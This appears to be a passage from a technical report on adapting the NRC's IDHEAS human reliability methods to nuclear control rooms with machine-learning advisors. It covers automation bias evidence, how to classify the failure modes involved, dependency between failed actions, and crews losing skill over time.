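In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong directives. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which suggests that a plant could more easily train crews to question a recommendation than to notice that one is missing. In an experiment with pilots, Mosier and colleagues tried to make them feel accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this correlation was found after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

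Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes another comparison relevant to replacing paper procedures with computerized ones. The article treats shutting down an engine as the error. Twenty-five percent of pilots with paper checklists shut one down, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically.

### Recommendations in control rooms

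The control-room experiments show that advice makes operators faster and more accurate, but like the experiments on diagnosis, they don't report how often operators follow wrong advice. In *Analyzing Operator States*, 47 participants handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with or without an AI system that recommended specific actions and settings. The researchers used questionnaires, eye tracking and smartwatches to measure response time, accuracy, workload and situational awareness. The system improved performance and reduced workload. The abstract also reports better situational awareness, but the introduction warns that awareness may fall and that operators may rely on the system too much.

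The same paper reports that in the nuclear procedure-selection experiment with 32 graduate students, errors and decision time each fell by 25 percent and decision accuracy rose by 18 percent. Choosing a procedure involves both diagnosis and decisionmaking, so these gains can't be attributed to CFM3 alone.

These studies also combine two kinds of help, because an advisor that recommends an action usually organizes the information as well. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) separated them. Thirty-five physicians and advanced practice providers worked through 12 medical emergencies: three with no AI support, three with AI-organized information, and six with that information plus recommendations. The researchers made some recommendations wrong on purpose and told participants only that the system could make mistakes. A simulator study could use nearly the same design. The information-only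 runs would show how well crews decide for themselves, and the runs with wrong recommendations would give a rate for CFM3.

### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 add

Skitka's experiment measured mainly over-reliance, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports rates for both kinds of error. Its participants received AI advice that was right in 75 percent of trials. They overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of all trials, including 20.8 percent where it was right and 9.7 percent where it was wrong. They therefore rejected 28 percent of the correct advice and accepted 61 percent of the wrong advice. They accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in about 64 percent of trials, whereas accepting all the advice would have been correct in 75 percent.

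The experiment also varied how the interface presented the advice. Between two of the conditions, the rate of following correct advice rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent. The rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent, but the researchers did not count this as a detectable change. People were more willing to accept advice of either kind and no better at telling good advice from bad.

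With override rates like these, a plant could also misread its own records. Suppose operators kept overriding 28 percent of right advice and 39 percent of wrong advice, but the advisor was right 99 times in 100. Almost 99 percent of their overrides would then be mistakes. Operators would probably override a better advisor less often, but most overrides would still be mistakes. A manager who saw those records might discourage overriding and so lose the rare override that prevents an accident.

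Researchers have not agreed on how much acceptance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, lists several tests in use. Under one, reliance is excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is right. Under another, it is excessive when they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The participants above did not rely excessively by either test, although they accepted most of the wrong advice. For a safety analysis, it is better to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately, because rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice have such different consequences.

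*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, used a stricter test for automation bias. It recorded each person's answer before showing any advice, and counted bias only when someone switched from that answer to a wrong recommendation. This is close to a crew abandoning a correct plan, though the design covers only commission errors.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports that over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when people had only short sessions spread over a longer period, so single-session simulator studies may understate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. In a control room, rejecting a recommendation usually takes more effort than accepting it, because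 the crew has to work out another response and defend it. A plant can reduce the difference in effort by having the supervisor state an intended action before the advisor shows its own.

### Licensed crews and written procedures

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and few had anything at stake. The evidence on whether experts do better is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine studies reported automation bias and four did not. All four of the latter had domain experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Three other studies that met the same conditions found only weak evidence of bias. The survey suggests that many earlier participants had no incentive to review the advice.

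Expertise does not remove the problem. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert were experts at a familiar task. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, participants who saw only the AI's label often answered wrongly when the AI was wrong. Expert tutors did so 66 percent of the time and non-experts 75.5 percent. When the AI gave written reasoning instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. Fluent explanations might therefore reduce the advantage that licensed operators get from their training.

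Written procedures are the main reason to expect operators in a nuclear control room to follow wrong recommendations less often. A crew that follows the advice to wait for main feedwater has to disregard a written instruction to start feed and bleed, and other operators can point to that instruction. This protection is incomplete, since Skitka's students also had a reliable standard to check against and mostly ignored it. Entering 65 percent into a risk model for licensed crews would be a mistake, but a rate near zero has no better support, because nobody has measured how often such crews follow a wrong recommendation against a clear procedure.

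The laboratory results probably apply best to situations that procedures don't cover. The NRC acknowledges that operators sometimes have to interpret or revise a procedure, or develop their own plan. Crews would most want a recommendation in these situations. If the advice were wrong, no written step would contradict it, so the crew's own evaluation in DM5 would be the main remaining check.

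## Action execution and coordination between teams

In the NRC example, once the supervisor decides to start feed and bleed, the operators stop the reactor coolant pumps, actuate safety injection, check the injection pumps and valve alignment, open the relief valves and confirm that coolant is leaving through them. This takes 7 to 9 of the 8 to 11 minutes that the crew needs. IDHEAS calls this function action execution and its failure CFM4. The NRC staff estimate the probability of that failure at 0.003, which is a base value of 0.001 for a straightforward procedure with many steps, tripled because the operators feel hurried. The staff leave out the last function, interteam coordination (CFM5), because one control-room crew does all the work.

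### Carrying out steps that a model wrote

Advisors that write out the steps affect execution more than those that only recommend an action, such as "start feed and bleed now". The NRC divides execution into five processors, E1 to E5. The effects of advice on each processor are inferred from the NRC's labels and its rules for CFM4.

E1 is assessing the action plan and its criteria, which includes knowing when the action is complete. For feed and bleed, some plants need one relief valve open, others need two, and some need a second train of injection pumps. A model that has learned from several plants could give a step that is correct for a different plant. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) found possible signs of mixing between plants when they had Claude Opus 4.1, a large language model, write tube-rupture scenarios from its training data alone. The scenarios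 were technically coherent, but safety injection started at 1,865 psig and the steam lines isolated at 585 psig. Hildebrandt and Arigi warn that these values may not belong to the same plant design. An advisor with access to the plant's own documents should do better. An operator would find this kind of error hard to spot, because each value could be correct for some plant.

In E2, operators develop or modify the action script, the sequence of movements they are about to make. Licensed operators have practiced their scripts on a simulator, so if the advisor lists the same steps in a different order, they have to suppress the practiced sequence. IDHEAS-ECA sets a base error probability of 0.1 for actions that require people to break automatic habits. That is a hundred times the base value in the feed-and-bleed example, so correct advice in an unfamiliar order could make execution much less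 reliable. A plant can avoid most of this added risk by having the advisor point to steps in the existing procedure.

E3, preparing the infrastructure for the action, matters little when the controls are on the panel but more elsewhere in the plant, where an operator has to travel, collect tools and put on protective equipment. If a generated list includes "connect the portable pump" but omits the hose fittings, the operator may have to make a second trip.

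E4 is implementing the script, where an operator can make slips such as turning the switch next to the right one. An advisor that highlights the correct control could prevent some of these slips. E5 is verifying the outcome and adjusting it. An advisor can monitor whether pressure responds as it should, but the operator may then stop checking it.

### Hard cases for CFM4

Like the other later modes, CFM4 assumes that the earlier functions succeeded. A crew that makes no slips while following bad advice to wait for main feedwater has therefore not failed in execution.

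Under the NRC guidance, analysts cannot neglect CFM4, failure of action execution, if the task requires manipulation. When Hildebrandt and Arigi had the language model analyze its own scenarios with IDHEAS-ECA, it omitted CFM4 for the task of stopping safety injection and gave no reason. An expert reviewer objected to the omission and judged errors of understanding and decisionmaking negligible for that task.

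A wrong setpoint is hard to classify because the setpoint is part of both the plan and its execution. In the NRC's second worked example, the crew cools and depressurizes the reactor after a small leak and refills the pressurizer to a specified level. Suppose the advisor's generated steps give a different level from the procedure, and the operator correctly copies the advisor's number. If the supervisor ordered the procedure, the failure is CFM4, through E2, because the crew had the right plan and the generated list was a faulty script for it. If the crew had decided to follow the generated steps instead of the procedure, the wrong level was part of that decision. The failure is then CFM3, because IDHEAS counts judgments about quantitative parameters as decisionmaking. An operator who mistypes a correct number has failed in E4, whichever document the number came from.

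Crews may never explicitly choose between the procedure and the generated list. The analyst can then follow the plant's rules and, if they give the procedure authority, treat its value as the planned one. If no document available to the crew contained the right value, the crew had little chance of catching the error, which is simpler to model as an equipment failure, like a hidden alarm.

One-click acceptance combines the decision and the action. An operator who clicks "accept" on a bad recommendation has done what he meant to do, so the failure is CFM3 or CFM2. If he meant to reject it and hit the wrong button, the slip is CFM4. The computer log would show the same click in both cases. The NRC notes that a slip can both omit the intended action and cause an unintended one. It advises analysts to model the unintended action separately if it changes the course of the accident, as shutting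 a relief valve during feed and bleed would.

A single button also tempts the analyst to lower the estimate. The NRC staff point out that if the feed-and-bleed steps count as few instead of many, CFM4 falls from 0.003 to 0.0003. But the software then carries out the remaining steps, and its failures have to appear somewhere in the risk model. The operator also has to find out whether the valves really opened. IDHEAS-ECA gives a weight of 4.5 to a control with inadequate feedback and 9 to an unclear division of work between human and automation. The method adds up the excess of each weight over 1, so with both problems and the time pressure the estimate is

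0.0001 × (1 + 2 + 3.5 + 8) = 0.00145.

This is about half the original figure, where the analyst might have claimed a tenth.

Skipped verification is hard to classify because "verification" can mean checking a diagnosis (U4), evaluating a recommendation (DM5) or confirming that the plant responded (E5). Only E5 belongs to CFM4. Skipping E5 matters when the operator turned the wrong switch and checking the pressure would have revealed the error. If he opened the right valves, he has still succeeded, so the skipped check is not a failure in itself.

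Skipping the check raises the error estimate because IDHEAS-ECA takes its base values from data on people who check their own work or have a colleague check it. Without such a check, the weight for execution is 10. In the feed-and-bleed example, the estimate becomes 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 9) = 0.012, four times the original. Another attribute with the same weight covers people who skip the check because they are rushed, and an analyst who scores both for one skipped check counts it twice.

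IDHEAS-ECA lets analysts reduce the error probability to account for recovery if the crew can go back and correct the error, a cue reveals it, someone is responsible for watching for the cue, and enough time remains. In feed and bleed, the spare time may be only 7 minutes. The NRC also warns that a recovery is worth less when it relies on the same context as the original failure. A model that wrote a wrong setpoint and then monitors the result will probably check the plant against that setpoint and report success, so analysts should give it no recovery credit for this error.

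### Is the advisor a member of the team?

*IDHEAS-ECA*, an undated page on a public nuclear wiki, proposes that analysts model an AI advisor as a team member. It calls the fifth function "teamwork" and defines it as coordinating with other crew members, communicating and maintaining shared awareness. The page argues that this function extends naturally to an AI system because it already covers people in a crew. It proposes new failure modes for several functions. The one under teamwork is "reconciliation failure", in which an operator who disagrees with the advisor accepts or dismisses its advice without investigating.

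The NRC's definition of interteam coordination doesn't cover exchanges between operators and a machine-learning advisor. It covers only interaction between teams, such as the control-room crew and operators elsewhere in the plant. Information sharing, supervision and peer checking within a crew are parts of detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution. If the advisor is a member of the crew, its exchanges with the operators belong to those four functions. They could fall under CFM5, failure of interteam coordination, only if the advisor were a separate team, but the NRC describes a team as a group of people and classes instruments and displays as systems. The wiki page cites NUREG-2199 as the source of the method, but the source is NUREG-2256.

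Hildebrandt and Arigi sent the language model's analysis of the tube ruptures to Xing and Chang, two experts who helped write IDHEAS-ECA. The model had consistently called the fifth function "Teamwork". One review comment was that this "should be replaced with interteam coordination" and that responding to a tube rupture typically needs no such coordination. The comment shows that the narrow definition is deliberate, but it doesn't address whether an advisor could be a team member, because the experts were correcting an analysis of an ordinary crew.

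One of the model's two scenarios included a steam valve stuck open and a loss of instrument air. If someone had to close such a valve by hand outside the control room, the crew would have to coordinate with field operators, and CFM5 could apply.

One reason to take the wiki's proposal seriously is that it has a precedent. The NRC based its five functions on an earlier report, NUREG-2114, which had a broader teamwork function. Working with a language model can also be more like working with a colleague than reading a gauge, because the operator can ask it why it disagrees. The wiki suggests that the operator interacts with the advisor during every function, which matches how the NRC treats colleagues within a crew. An analyst can adopt that part by asking what the advisor contributed to each of the first four functions. The NRC also intended IDHEAS-G as a basis for methods tailored to particular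 applications, so someone could build a version with a separate function for working with an advisor, though it would need its own error data.

In the current IDHEAS-ECA, moving these disagreements to CFM5 (interteam coordination) would distort the estimated error probability. CFM5 assumes that the people involved performed the other functions correctly, and an operator who blindly accepts a wrong diagnosis has not. The factor for unreliable information also has no effect on CFM5. A misleading source gives a base error probability of 0.3 under CFM2 (understanding), but it would not change the CFM5 estimate, which could be as low as 0.001. A failure to reconcile the crew's and advisor's conclusions is better kept under CFM2 or CFM3 (decisionmaking), like any other disagreement between them.

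### When advice does cause a coordination failure

In an emergency, a team of engineers called the technical support center may assist the control room from outside. The NRC generally treats field operators as a separate team too, because their objectives can be independent of the control room's. When more than one of these teams receives or passes on advice, any of the seven processors of interteam coordination can fail. The examples in the table are inferences from the NRC's labels.

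| Processor | How advice can make it fail |
|---|---|
| T1: establish or adapt the teamwork infrastructure | Nobody has settled whether an advisor's message to field operators counts as an order from the control room. |
| T2: manage information | The support center learns that the advisor's repair estimate is wrong and doesn't pass on the correction. |
| T3: maintain shared situational awareness | Two teams see different advice, and each assumes that the other sees the same. |
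| T4: manage resources | Two advisors recommend jobs that need the same electricians. |
| T5: plan joint activities | Each team has a sound generated plan, but the two plans need the same water tank. |
| T6: implement decisions and commands | The control room orders a generated plan, and the field team never receives half of it. |
| T7: verify, modify and control the implementation | The advisor revises its recommendation, the control room changes course, and nobody tells the team in the field. |

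The clearest case of failed coordination is when two teams receive different advice. For example, the control room's advisor might use live data and recommend feed and bleed, while the support center's copy receives data ten minutes late and still recommends restoring main feedwater. The crew correctly assesses the plant and decides to start feed and bleed. One block valve has no power, so the crew needs an electrician, but the support center has just sent all the electricians to the feedwater pump. Each team acts sensibly on the advice it has, but neither finds out that the other's advice is different. This is CFM5, through T3 and T4, and it resembles the NRC example of a technical support center that fails to coordinate with an emergency response center over equipment.

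The event in the risk model is the failure to start feed and bleed. The control room understood the plant well enough to start feed and bleed but lacked an electrician, whom it could have kept by telling the support center the current levels. The failure is therefore not CFM2, even if the support center misunderstood the plant.

If the support center phones the control room with outdated advice and the crew abandons a correct plan, the failure is CFM2 or CFM3, because the message arrived intact and the crew gave it too much weight. If the center's engineer says "don't wait for the pump" and the crew hears "wait for the pump", the failure is CFM5.

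For action execution (CFM4), IDHEAS-ECA sets a base probability of 0.05 when the action requires close coordination between people in different places. It has separate entries for communication between teams under CFM5. Both seem to apply when a control room operator reads machine-generated steps over the radio to a field operator at a valve. Analysts could avoid double counting by using CFM4 when the two operators understood each other but mistimed their movements, and CFM5 when the message was lost or unclear.

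Adding CFM5 can considerably raise the total probability of a cognitive failure. For moderately complex communication between teams, the base probability is 0.01, and poor information management across teams doubles it. In the feed-and-bleed example, this would raise the total from the NRC staff's figure of 0.0082 to about 0.028. A simple notification has a base probability of only 0.0015, so the increase depends heavily on how complicated the message is. If a plant installs the advisor in the support center and has engineers phone its recommendations to the control room, it introduces this failure mode, which a screen in the control room would avoid. But the engineers may catch bad advice before it reaches the crew.

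Showing both teams identical advice would prevent the conflict over the electricians, but it would make the support center less useful as a second opinion, because one error in the model could mislead both teams. A plant could instead show the time of the underlying data on every recommendation and have the teams read that time aloud whenever they exchange advice. In the example, the ten-minute gap would have come up in the first phone call.

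## Failures that the five modes describe poorly or not at all

The NRC calls IDHEAS-ECA "technology neutral" and includes both analog and digital control rooms in its scope. Its functions still apply when the equipment changes, because people still have to notice, understand, decide and act. However, *Report 5*, a summary on the same wiki that proposed treating the advisor as a team member, examines three methods, including IDHEAS-ECA, and concludes that none can model how an operator interacts with an AI system without modification. It finds IDHEAS-ECA the easiest to extend.

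Neither view has much evidence behind it. *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, Xing and Chang's paper on digital instrumentation and control, argues that the five modes apply to any human task and that digital equipment changes only which processor is likely to fail and which conditions matter. Xing and Chang call their analysis preliminary, and both helped write the method they were assessing. Their two case studies concern carrying out simple actions in a digital environment, not weighing advice. *Report 5* describes all its numbers as illustrative because, as of April 2026, it had found no data from evaluations of AI in nuclear settings.

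The five functions are also so broad that almost any mistake fits under one of them. That makes the NRC's claim easy to satisfy, but satisfying it doesn't show that the method is adequate, because an analyst also has to identify the failure in advance, estimate its probability and connect it to other failures in the plant's risk model.

### What the proposed failure modes name

IDHEAS uses the term "cognitive failure mode" only for what broke down. If an operator misses an alarm, the failure mode is "failure of detection". The operator's expectation of a quiet panel is the mental mechanism behind the failure, and IDHEAS-G describes such mechanisms at a lower level, beneath the processors. A crowded display is a condition that made the failure more likely, and the method records such conditions as performance-influencing factors (PIFs). The NRC tells analysts to choose failure modes by "the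 nature of the task, not the PIFs".

The wiki page *IDHEAS-ECA* defines automation bias as following an incorrect AI recommendation without independent evaluation, and places it under decisionmaking. Adopting a wrong recommendation is already CFM3, failure of decisionmaking, and skipping the evaluation is already a failure of DM5. The term adds a mechanism, the operator's tendency to defer to the machine, which also operates outside decisionmaking. It can lead an operator to stop watching the gauges (CFM1, detection) or to accept a wrong diagnosis (CFM2, understanding). If automation bias were a sixth mode, an analyst who added up all the modes would count some errors twice.

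*Report 5* shows how easily this happens. It lists automation bias as a failure mode for IDHEAS-ECA but also treats it as a performance-shaping factor (PSF), an older name for an influencing factor. The report names this "automation bias PSF" as one of two factors that dominate the uncertainty in its results.

An advisor gives the crew the new task of judging whether to rely on it, but this task uses a mental function that decisionmaking already covers. The NRC's list of decisionmaking activities includes making "a go/no-go decision for a prespecified action", which is a fair description of accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The newness of the task, which defenders of the proposal could cite, therefore doesn't justify a separate failure mode. A more detailed entry under DM5, such as "recommendation adopted without evaluation", would still be useful, and a version of the method tailored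 to advisors could include one.

The wiki's definition of alert fatigue combines all three levels, a condition (a history of low-value alerts), a mechanism (a learned habit of ignoring them) and a failure (a missed genuine alert). CFM1 or CFM2 already covers that failure, so alert fatigue doesn't need its own failure mode. However, IDHEAS-ECA has no detection attribute for the condition. The "mental fatigue" factor doesn't cover it, because a fully rested operator can still ignore a screen that raised 200 false alerts last month.

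Mode confusion comes closest to naming a failure. The wiki uses the term for an operator's misunderstanding of the AI system's operating mode, context or confidence level. For example, an advisor might switch from live readings to estimated values after a network fault without the crew noticing. If the crew then misjudges the plant's condition, the failure is CFM2. If it still diagnoses the plant correctly, its mistake about the advisor has done no harm and doesn't need to be in the risk model. Mode confusion is therefore a special case of CFM2, and the NRC already has a factor for systems whose operation is not transparent to personnel.

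*Report 5* also proposes new influencing factors, including the AI system's reliability and the correctness of its recommendation. The wiki rightly treats reliability as a condition. Correctness, however, determines what counts as an error, since following the advice is a success if the advice is right and may be a failure if it is wrong. So it belongs in the event tree, the part of the risk model that branches according to what works and what fails. *Report 5* also proposes a branch for it there, and an analyst who used both the factor and the branch would count the same bad advice twice.

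One gap in the list of decisionmaking failures predates the discussion of AI. In *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*, a review of the draft IDHEAS-G report, the risk consultant Stetkar (2020) noticed that the NRC had deleted the entry "misinterpretation or misuse of selected information". The remaining DM3 entries cover selecting too little information or the wrong information. Stetkar asked what now covered people who have the right information and use it badly. He thought "choose inappropriate strategy or options" under DM4 might be intended to cover them, but he couldn't tell.

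A machine-learning advisor gives a crew new opportunities to treat a probable outcome as certain. For example, a supervisor may read an accurate estimate that main feedwater has an 80 percent chance of returning and plan as if it certainly will. CFM3 covers this error, but the detailed list no longer has an entry that describes it well.

### Harmful actions that an advisor suggests

In a risk model, an error of omission is a needed action that nobody takes, and an error of commission is a harmful action that somebody takes. The aviation researchers who studied automation bias used "commission error" to mean following a wrong directive. By their definition, a crew that follows wrong advice to wait for main feedwater makes a commission error. In the risk model, the same error is an omission because nobody starts feed and bleed. It is easy to include because the model already contains an event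 for that failure.

Now suppose the crew starts feed and bleed, and the advisor wrongly infers from a high pressurizer level that the reactor has enough water. It recommends stopping the injection pumps, and the crew stops them. Operators at Three Mile Island cut back injection in 1979 for a similar reason, without an advisor. The five modes can classify the error in this scenario as CFM2 if the crew believed the reactor had enough water, or as CFM3 if the crew knew it might not and stopped the pumps anyway. But the risk model may contain no event called "crew stops injection", and an analyst has to think of the event before classifying it.

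Under the NRC's guidance, analysts look for errors of commission that meet two conditions. The action directly disables something the plant needs, and there is a rational justification for thinking that well-meaning people might take it, usually because they have competing goals or can't fully evaluate the consequences. Without a machine-learning advisor, an analyst can look for such justifications in the procedures, the training and the instruments that might mislead a crew. An advisor can supply a justification for any action it can recommend, so many additional harmful actions become plausible.

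The NRC acknowledges that IDHEAS-G has no systematic way to identify errors of commission and lists their treatment as an area for further research. It suggests traditional hazard analysis for routine work, such as handling spent fuel. It also refers analysts to ATHEANA, an older NRC method for finding "error-forcing contexts", which are circumstances that make a mistake seem reasonable. *Report 5* argues that AI adds a new error-forcing context, in which its recommendation makes the wrong action look correct.

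An advisor makes the search easier in one respect, because an analyst can run the software on ten thousand accidents but can't ask a crew what it would do in each. A plant could run the advisor on every accident sequence in its risk model, simulate the failure of each sensor in turn, and list every recommendation that would disable a needed system. Each one would be a candidate for a new human failure event, which is a failed human action that the risk model includes.

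The list would still be incomplete because it would cover only accidents that somebody had simulated, and because a language model might answer differently on a second run. Each new event would also take work. Stetkar argued that analysts need to describe the scenario in writing whenever they define a new failure event, and he worried that the draft guidance would lead them to do so only for the baseline scenario.

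### One wrong output, two failed actions

IDHEAS-ECA works fairly well when one wrong output causes errors in several functions within a single action, because the analyst assigns the failure to the first function that went wrong.

The problem arises when an accident sequence contains two actions and core damage follows only if both fail. Suppose the advisor is wrong in 6 percent of accidents, and wrong advice makes the crew fail each action with probability 0.3, which is the NRC's base value for a misleading source under CFM2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the crew never fails when the advice is right. Over all accidents, each action then fails with probability

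0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018.

An analyst who treats the two failures as independent multiplies 0.018 by itself and gets about 0.0003. But if the advisor is wrong for one action, it is wrong for both, so the correct figure is

0.06 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0054.

This is about 17 times higher. The ratio is 1 divided by the advisor's error rate, so a more accurate advisor makes the relative mistake larger, even though it lowers the risk. Stetkar raised a related concern about fear for personal safety. The method scores this fear task by task, although it can affect many decisions in the same accident.

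### Why the dependency model misses the advisor

Human reliability analysts call this problem dependency, and the NRC has a model for it. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) explains how to estimate the effect of one human failure on the next. The analyst takes two human failure events (HFE1 and HFE2) from the same accident sequence, with no relevant successful action between them, and checks whether they share functions or systems, people, a location or a procedure, or happen close together in time. If none of these applies, the model treats the events as independent.

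If at least one applies, the analyst asks how HFE1 changed the conditions for HFE2. The first failure may have used up time or complicated the task, which Kichline and colleagues call consequential dependency. It may have left the crew with a wrong picture of the plant (cognitive dependency), or used up staff, tools, water or electricity (resource-sharing dependency). In the screening version of the method, the analyst gives each change an impact value, *P*d, and combines these with *P*2, the probability of HFE2 on its own:

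probability of HFE2 after HFE1 = 1 − (1 − *P*2) × (1 − *P*d1) × (1 − *P*d2) × …

For example, a crew might fail to restore main feedwater and then have to start feed and bleed. The same people do both, and both actions remove heat from the reactor. In the NRC's example, a cognitive failure to start feed and bleed has a probability of 0.0082. If the crew misunderstands the plant's state during the first failure and still does during the second, and the analyst gives this an impact of 0.05 (an illustrative value), the probability rises to about 0.058, seven times the original.

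IDHEAS-DEP improves on earlier models, which assumed that failures by different people or in different places were almost independent. The NRC points out in IDHEAS-G that a supervisor who misunderstands an accident can mislead operators in several places at once. A machine-learning advisor that gives wrong advice can do the same, but IDHEAS-DEP as written does not account for this.

The dependency model starts from a human failure, so an advisor's error alone does not trigger it. If the crew rejects the wrong advice during the first action, there is no HFE1, and the model does not prompt the analyst to consider that the same advice will be on the screen during the second action. If the sequence contains only one human action, the analyst ordinarily doesn't carry out a dependency analysis.

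Even when the crew fails twice, the guidance excludes most of the advisor's effect, because Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without HFE1. Suppose the advisor displays a message attributing low steam generator levels to faulty instruments, so the crew neither restores feedwater nor starts feed and bleed. The advisor would have displayed that message whether or not the first action failed, so the analyst can count only what the first failure added, such as the crew's stronger commitment to the wrong explanation.

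The checks for a relationship between events can also miss a shared source of advice. For example, a control-room crew and, hours later, a repair team in another building might both act on advice from one faulty model. They work on different systems, with different people and procedures, so an analyst could answer "no" to every question in the checks and declare the failures independent. The guidance mentions "coupled systems or processes", but that phrase refers to systems connected through automatic responses or needed resources. An analyst would have to stretch it to include a common source of advice.

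A success between two failures raises a similar problem. In IDHEAS-DEP, a relevant success breaks the dependency because it can correct a crew's wrong understanding of the plant. But a crew using a machine-learning advisor may have succeeded only because the advice for that action happened to be right, and its understanding may still be wrong.

The guidance makes one exception that suggests a solution. Kichline and colleagues set the probability of a second failure to 1 if both actions use the same faulty procedure, the fault makes the first failure likely, and the crew has no opportunity to recover. In this case they let an earlier, non-human cause link the two failures. If a plant's rules require the crew to follow the advisor's recommendations, the advisor is effectively part of the procedure, and an analyst could reasonably apply the same rule. If the crew is free to reject the advice,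 a probability of 1 is too high. The students in the aviation experiment followed most of the wrong directives but still rejected about a third of them.

The simplest adaptation is to put the advisor's error into the event tree ahead of both actions. On the branch where the output is wrong, the analyst estimates the failure probability of each action given misleading information, and on the other branch, given good advice. This gives the 0.0054 in the example above, and IDHEAS-DEP then has to cover only what the first human failure adds. *Report 5* proposes a second branch for whether the operator follows or overrides the recommendation. IDHEAS-ECA doesn't need it, because the probabilities for CFM2 and CFM3 already include the chance that the crew goes wrong when the advice is wrong.

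A single event-tree branch is too crude if the advisor changes its output several times during an accident. Hamza's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, uses a more flexible structure. Its Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) connect individual failure modes and influencing factors across events instead of adjusting each event as a whole. An analyst could add the advisor's output to such a network and link it to every failure mode it affects. Hamza also models several reactors that share a control room, where one advisor might serve them all. Such a network needs many more probabilities than the event-tree branch, and Hamza lists errors of commission among the limitations.

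### When the crew and the advisor fail in the same accidents

An advisor's error and a crew's error can also be related when neither causes the other, because both errors are more likely in an accident that is new to the model and the crew. Operators get little practice with rare accidents, and the model has few examples of them to learn from. If engineers train the model on runs from the simulator that the crew practices on, a flaw in the simulator can lead both to make the same error.

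This can make an advisor look like a much better safeguard than it is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 percent of accidents are unfamiliar. The advisor is wrong in 60 percent of them and in 2 percent of the others. When it is wrong, the crew fails to correct it in 30 percent of the unfamiliar accidents and 1 percent of the others. If an analyst averages each rate over all accidents, the advisor is wrong 4.9 percent of the time and the crew fails to correct it 2.45 percent of the time, which together give a failure probability of 0.0012. Calculated separately for each kind of accident, the probability is

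0.05 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0092,

nearly eight times as high. Almost all of it comes from the unfamiliar accidents.

IDHEAS-ECA scores how familiar a scenario is to the crew but has no equivalent score for the advisor, and a scenario can be familiar to one and new to the other. For example, after a plant replaces a pump, the crew trains on the new one, but the advisor may still predict the old pump's flow readings. This case is less dangerous than an accident that is new to both, because the crew is well placed to notice the advisor's mistake.

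Analysts can handle this without a new failure mode. The NRC allows them to split one human failure event into several when circumstances differ enough, and gives the example of a less experienced and a more experienced crew. Splitting the event into familiar and unfamiliar accidents would keep the two error rates together. Deciding which accidents are unfamiliar to the model is hard, since its developers may not know until it fails.

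### Losing skill and vigilance over time

A crew that works with a good advisor for five years may become worse at diagnosing accidents without it. This loss is a condition rather than a failure mode, because nothing fails until the crew needs the skill in an accident. The NRC's training factor partly covers this loss, since it includes how long ago people trained and whether they trained on this kind of event. But a crew can attend every simulator session and still lose the skill if the advisor is always on. The relevant interval for skill loss is the time since the crew last diagnosed an accident without the advisor.

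The loss matters most when the advisor is unavailable. The error probabilities calculated before the advisor was installed may then be too low, because they describe a crew that diagnosed accidents by itself every time it trained. A plant could check for this by running some simulator sessions without the advisor each year and comparing the results over time. The sessions would also help preserve the skill.

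Vigilance can decline within a single shift. IDHEAS-ECA covers this decline under mental fatigue, which it attributes to long, nonroutine or mentally demanding tasks. An operator who supervises a reliable advisor instead has too little to do. An analyst can treat hours of monitoring as a long task, but the factor's short description doesn't mention boredom, so the analyst could easily decide that a quiet shift has no effect.

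The table lists each failure with the part of the method that covers it and what an analyst would have to add.

| Failure | Where it fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A mechanism behind CFM1, CFM2 or CFM3 | A detailed entry for adopting a recommendation without evaluating it |
| Alert fatigue | CFM1 if the operator doesn't read the alert, CFM2 if he reads and dismisses it | A detection attribute for a source with a record of false alerts |
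| Mode confusion | CFM2, if it leads to a wrong picture of the plant | A detailed entry for misjudging the advisor's mode or inputs |
| Misuse of correct advice | CFM3, probably under DM4 | The entry that the NRC deleted from its 2020 draft |
| Harmful action that the advisor recommends | CFM2 or CFM3, once an analyst has thought of it | A systematic way to find such actions in advance |
| One wrong output that causes two actions to fail | Each action under its own failure mode | An event for the advisor's error that comes before both actions |
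| Crew and advisor both fail in an unfamiliar accident | Scenario familiarity for the crew, equipment failure for the advisor | A link between the two error rates |
| Loss of skill | Partly under the training factor | A measure of how well crews perform without the advisor |
| Loss of vigilance | Partly under mental fatigue | An explicit attribute for having too little to do |

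## Scoring the three factors that set the base error probability

To estimate how likely a failure mode is, an analyst describes the task's conditions with the 20 performance-influencing factors. Three of them (scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity) set the base human error probability, and the other 17 scale it. The NRC tells analysts to score the base factors first, because some of the others cover the same difficulties. For example, if a procedure offers several strategies, the analyst scores the choice under task complexity and doesn't also score the procedure for requiring judgment.

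Each factor has a list of attributes, which are adverse conditions that raise the error probability. None of the attributes listed for the base factors mentions advice from a trained model, so the scores below are inferences from the NRC's wording.

### From attributes to a probability

Let *P* be the probability of the human failure event. Then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*t),

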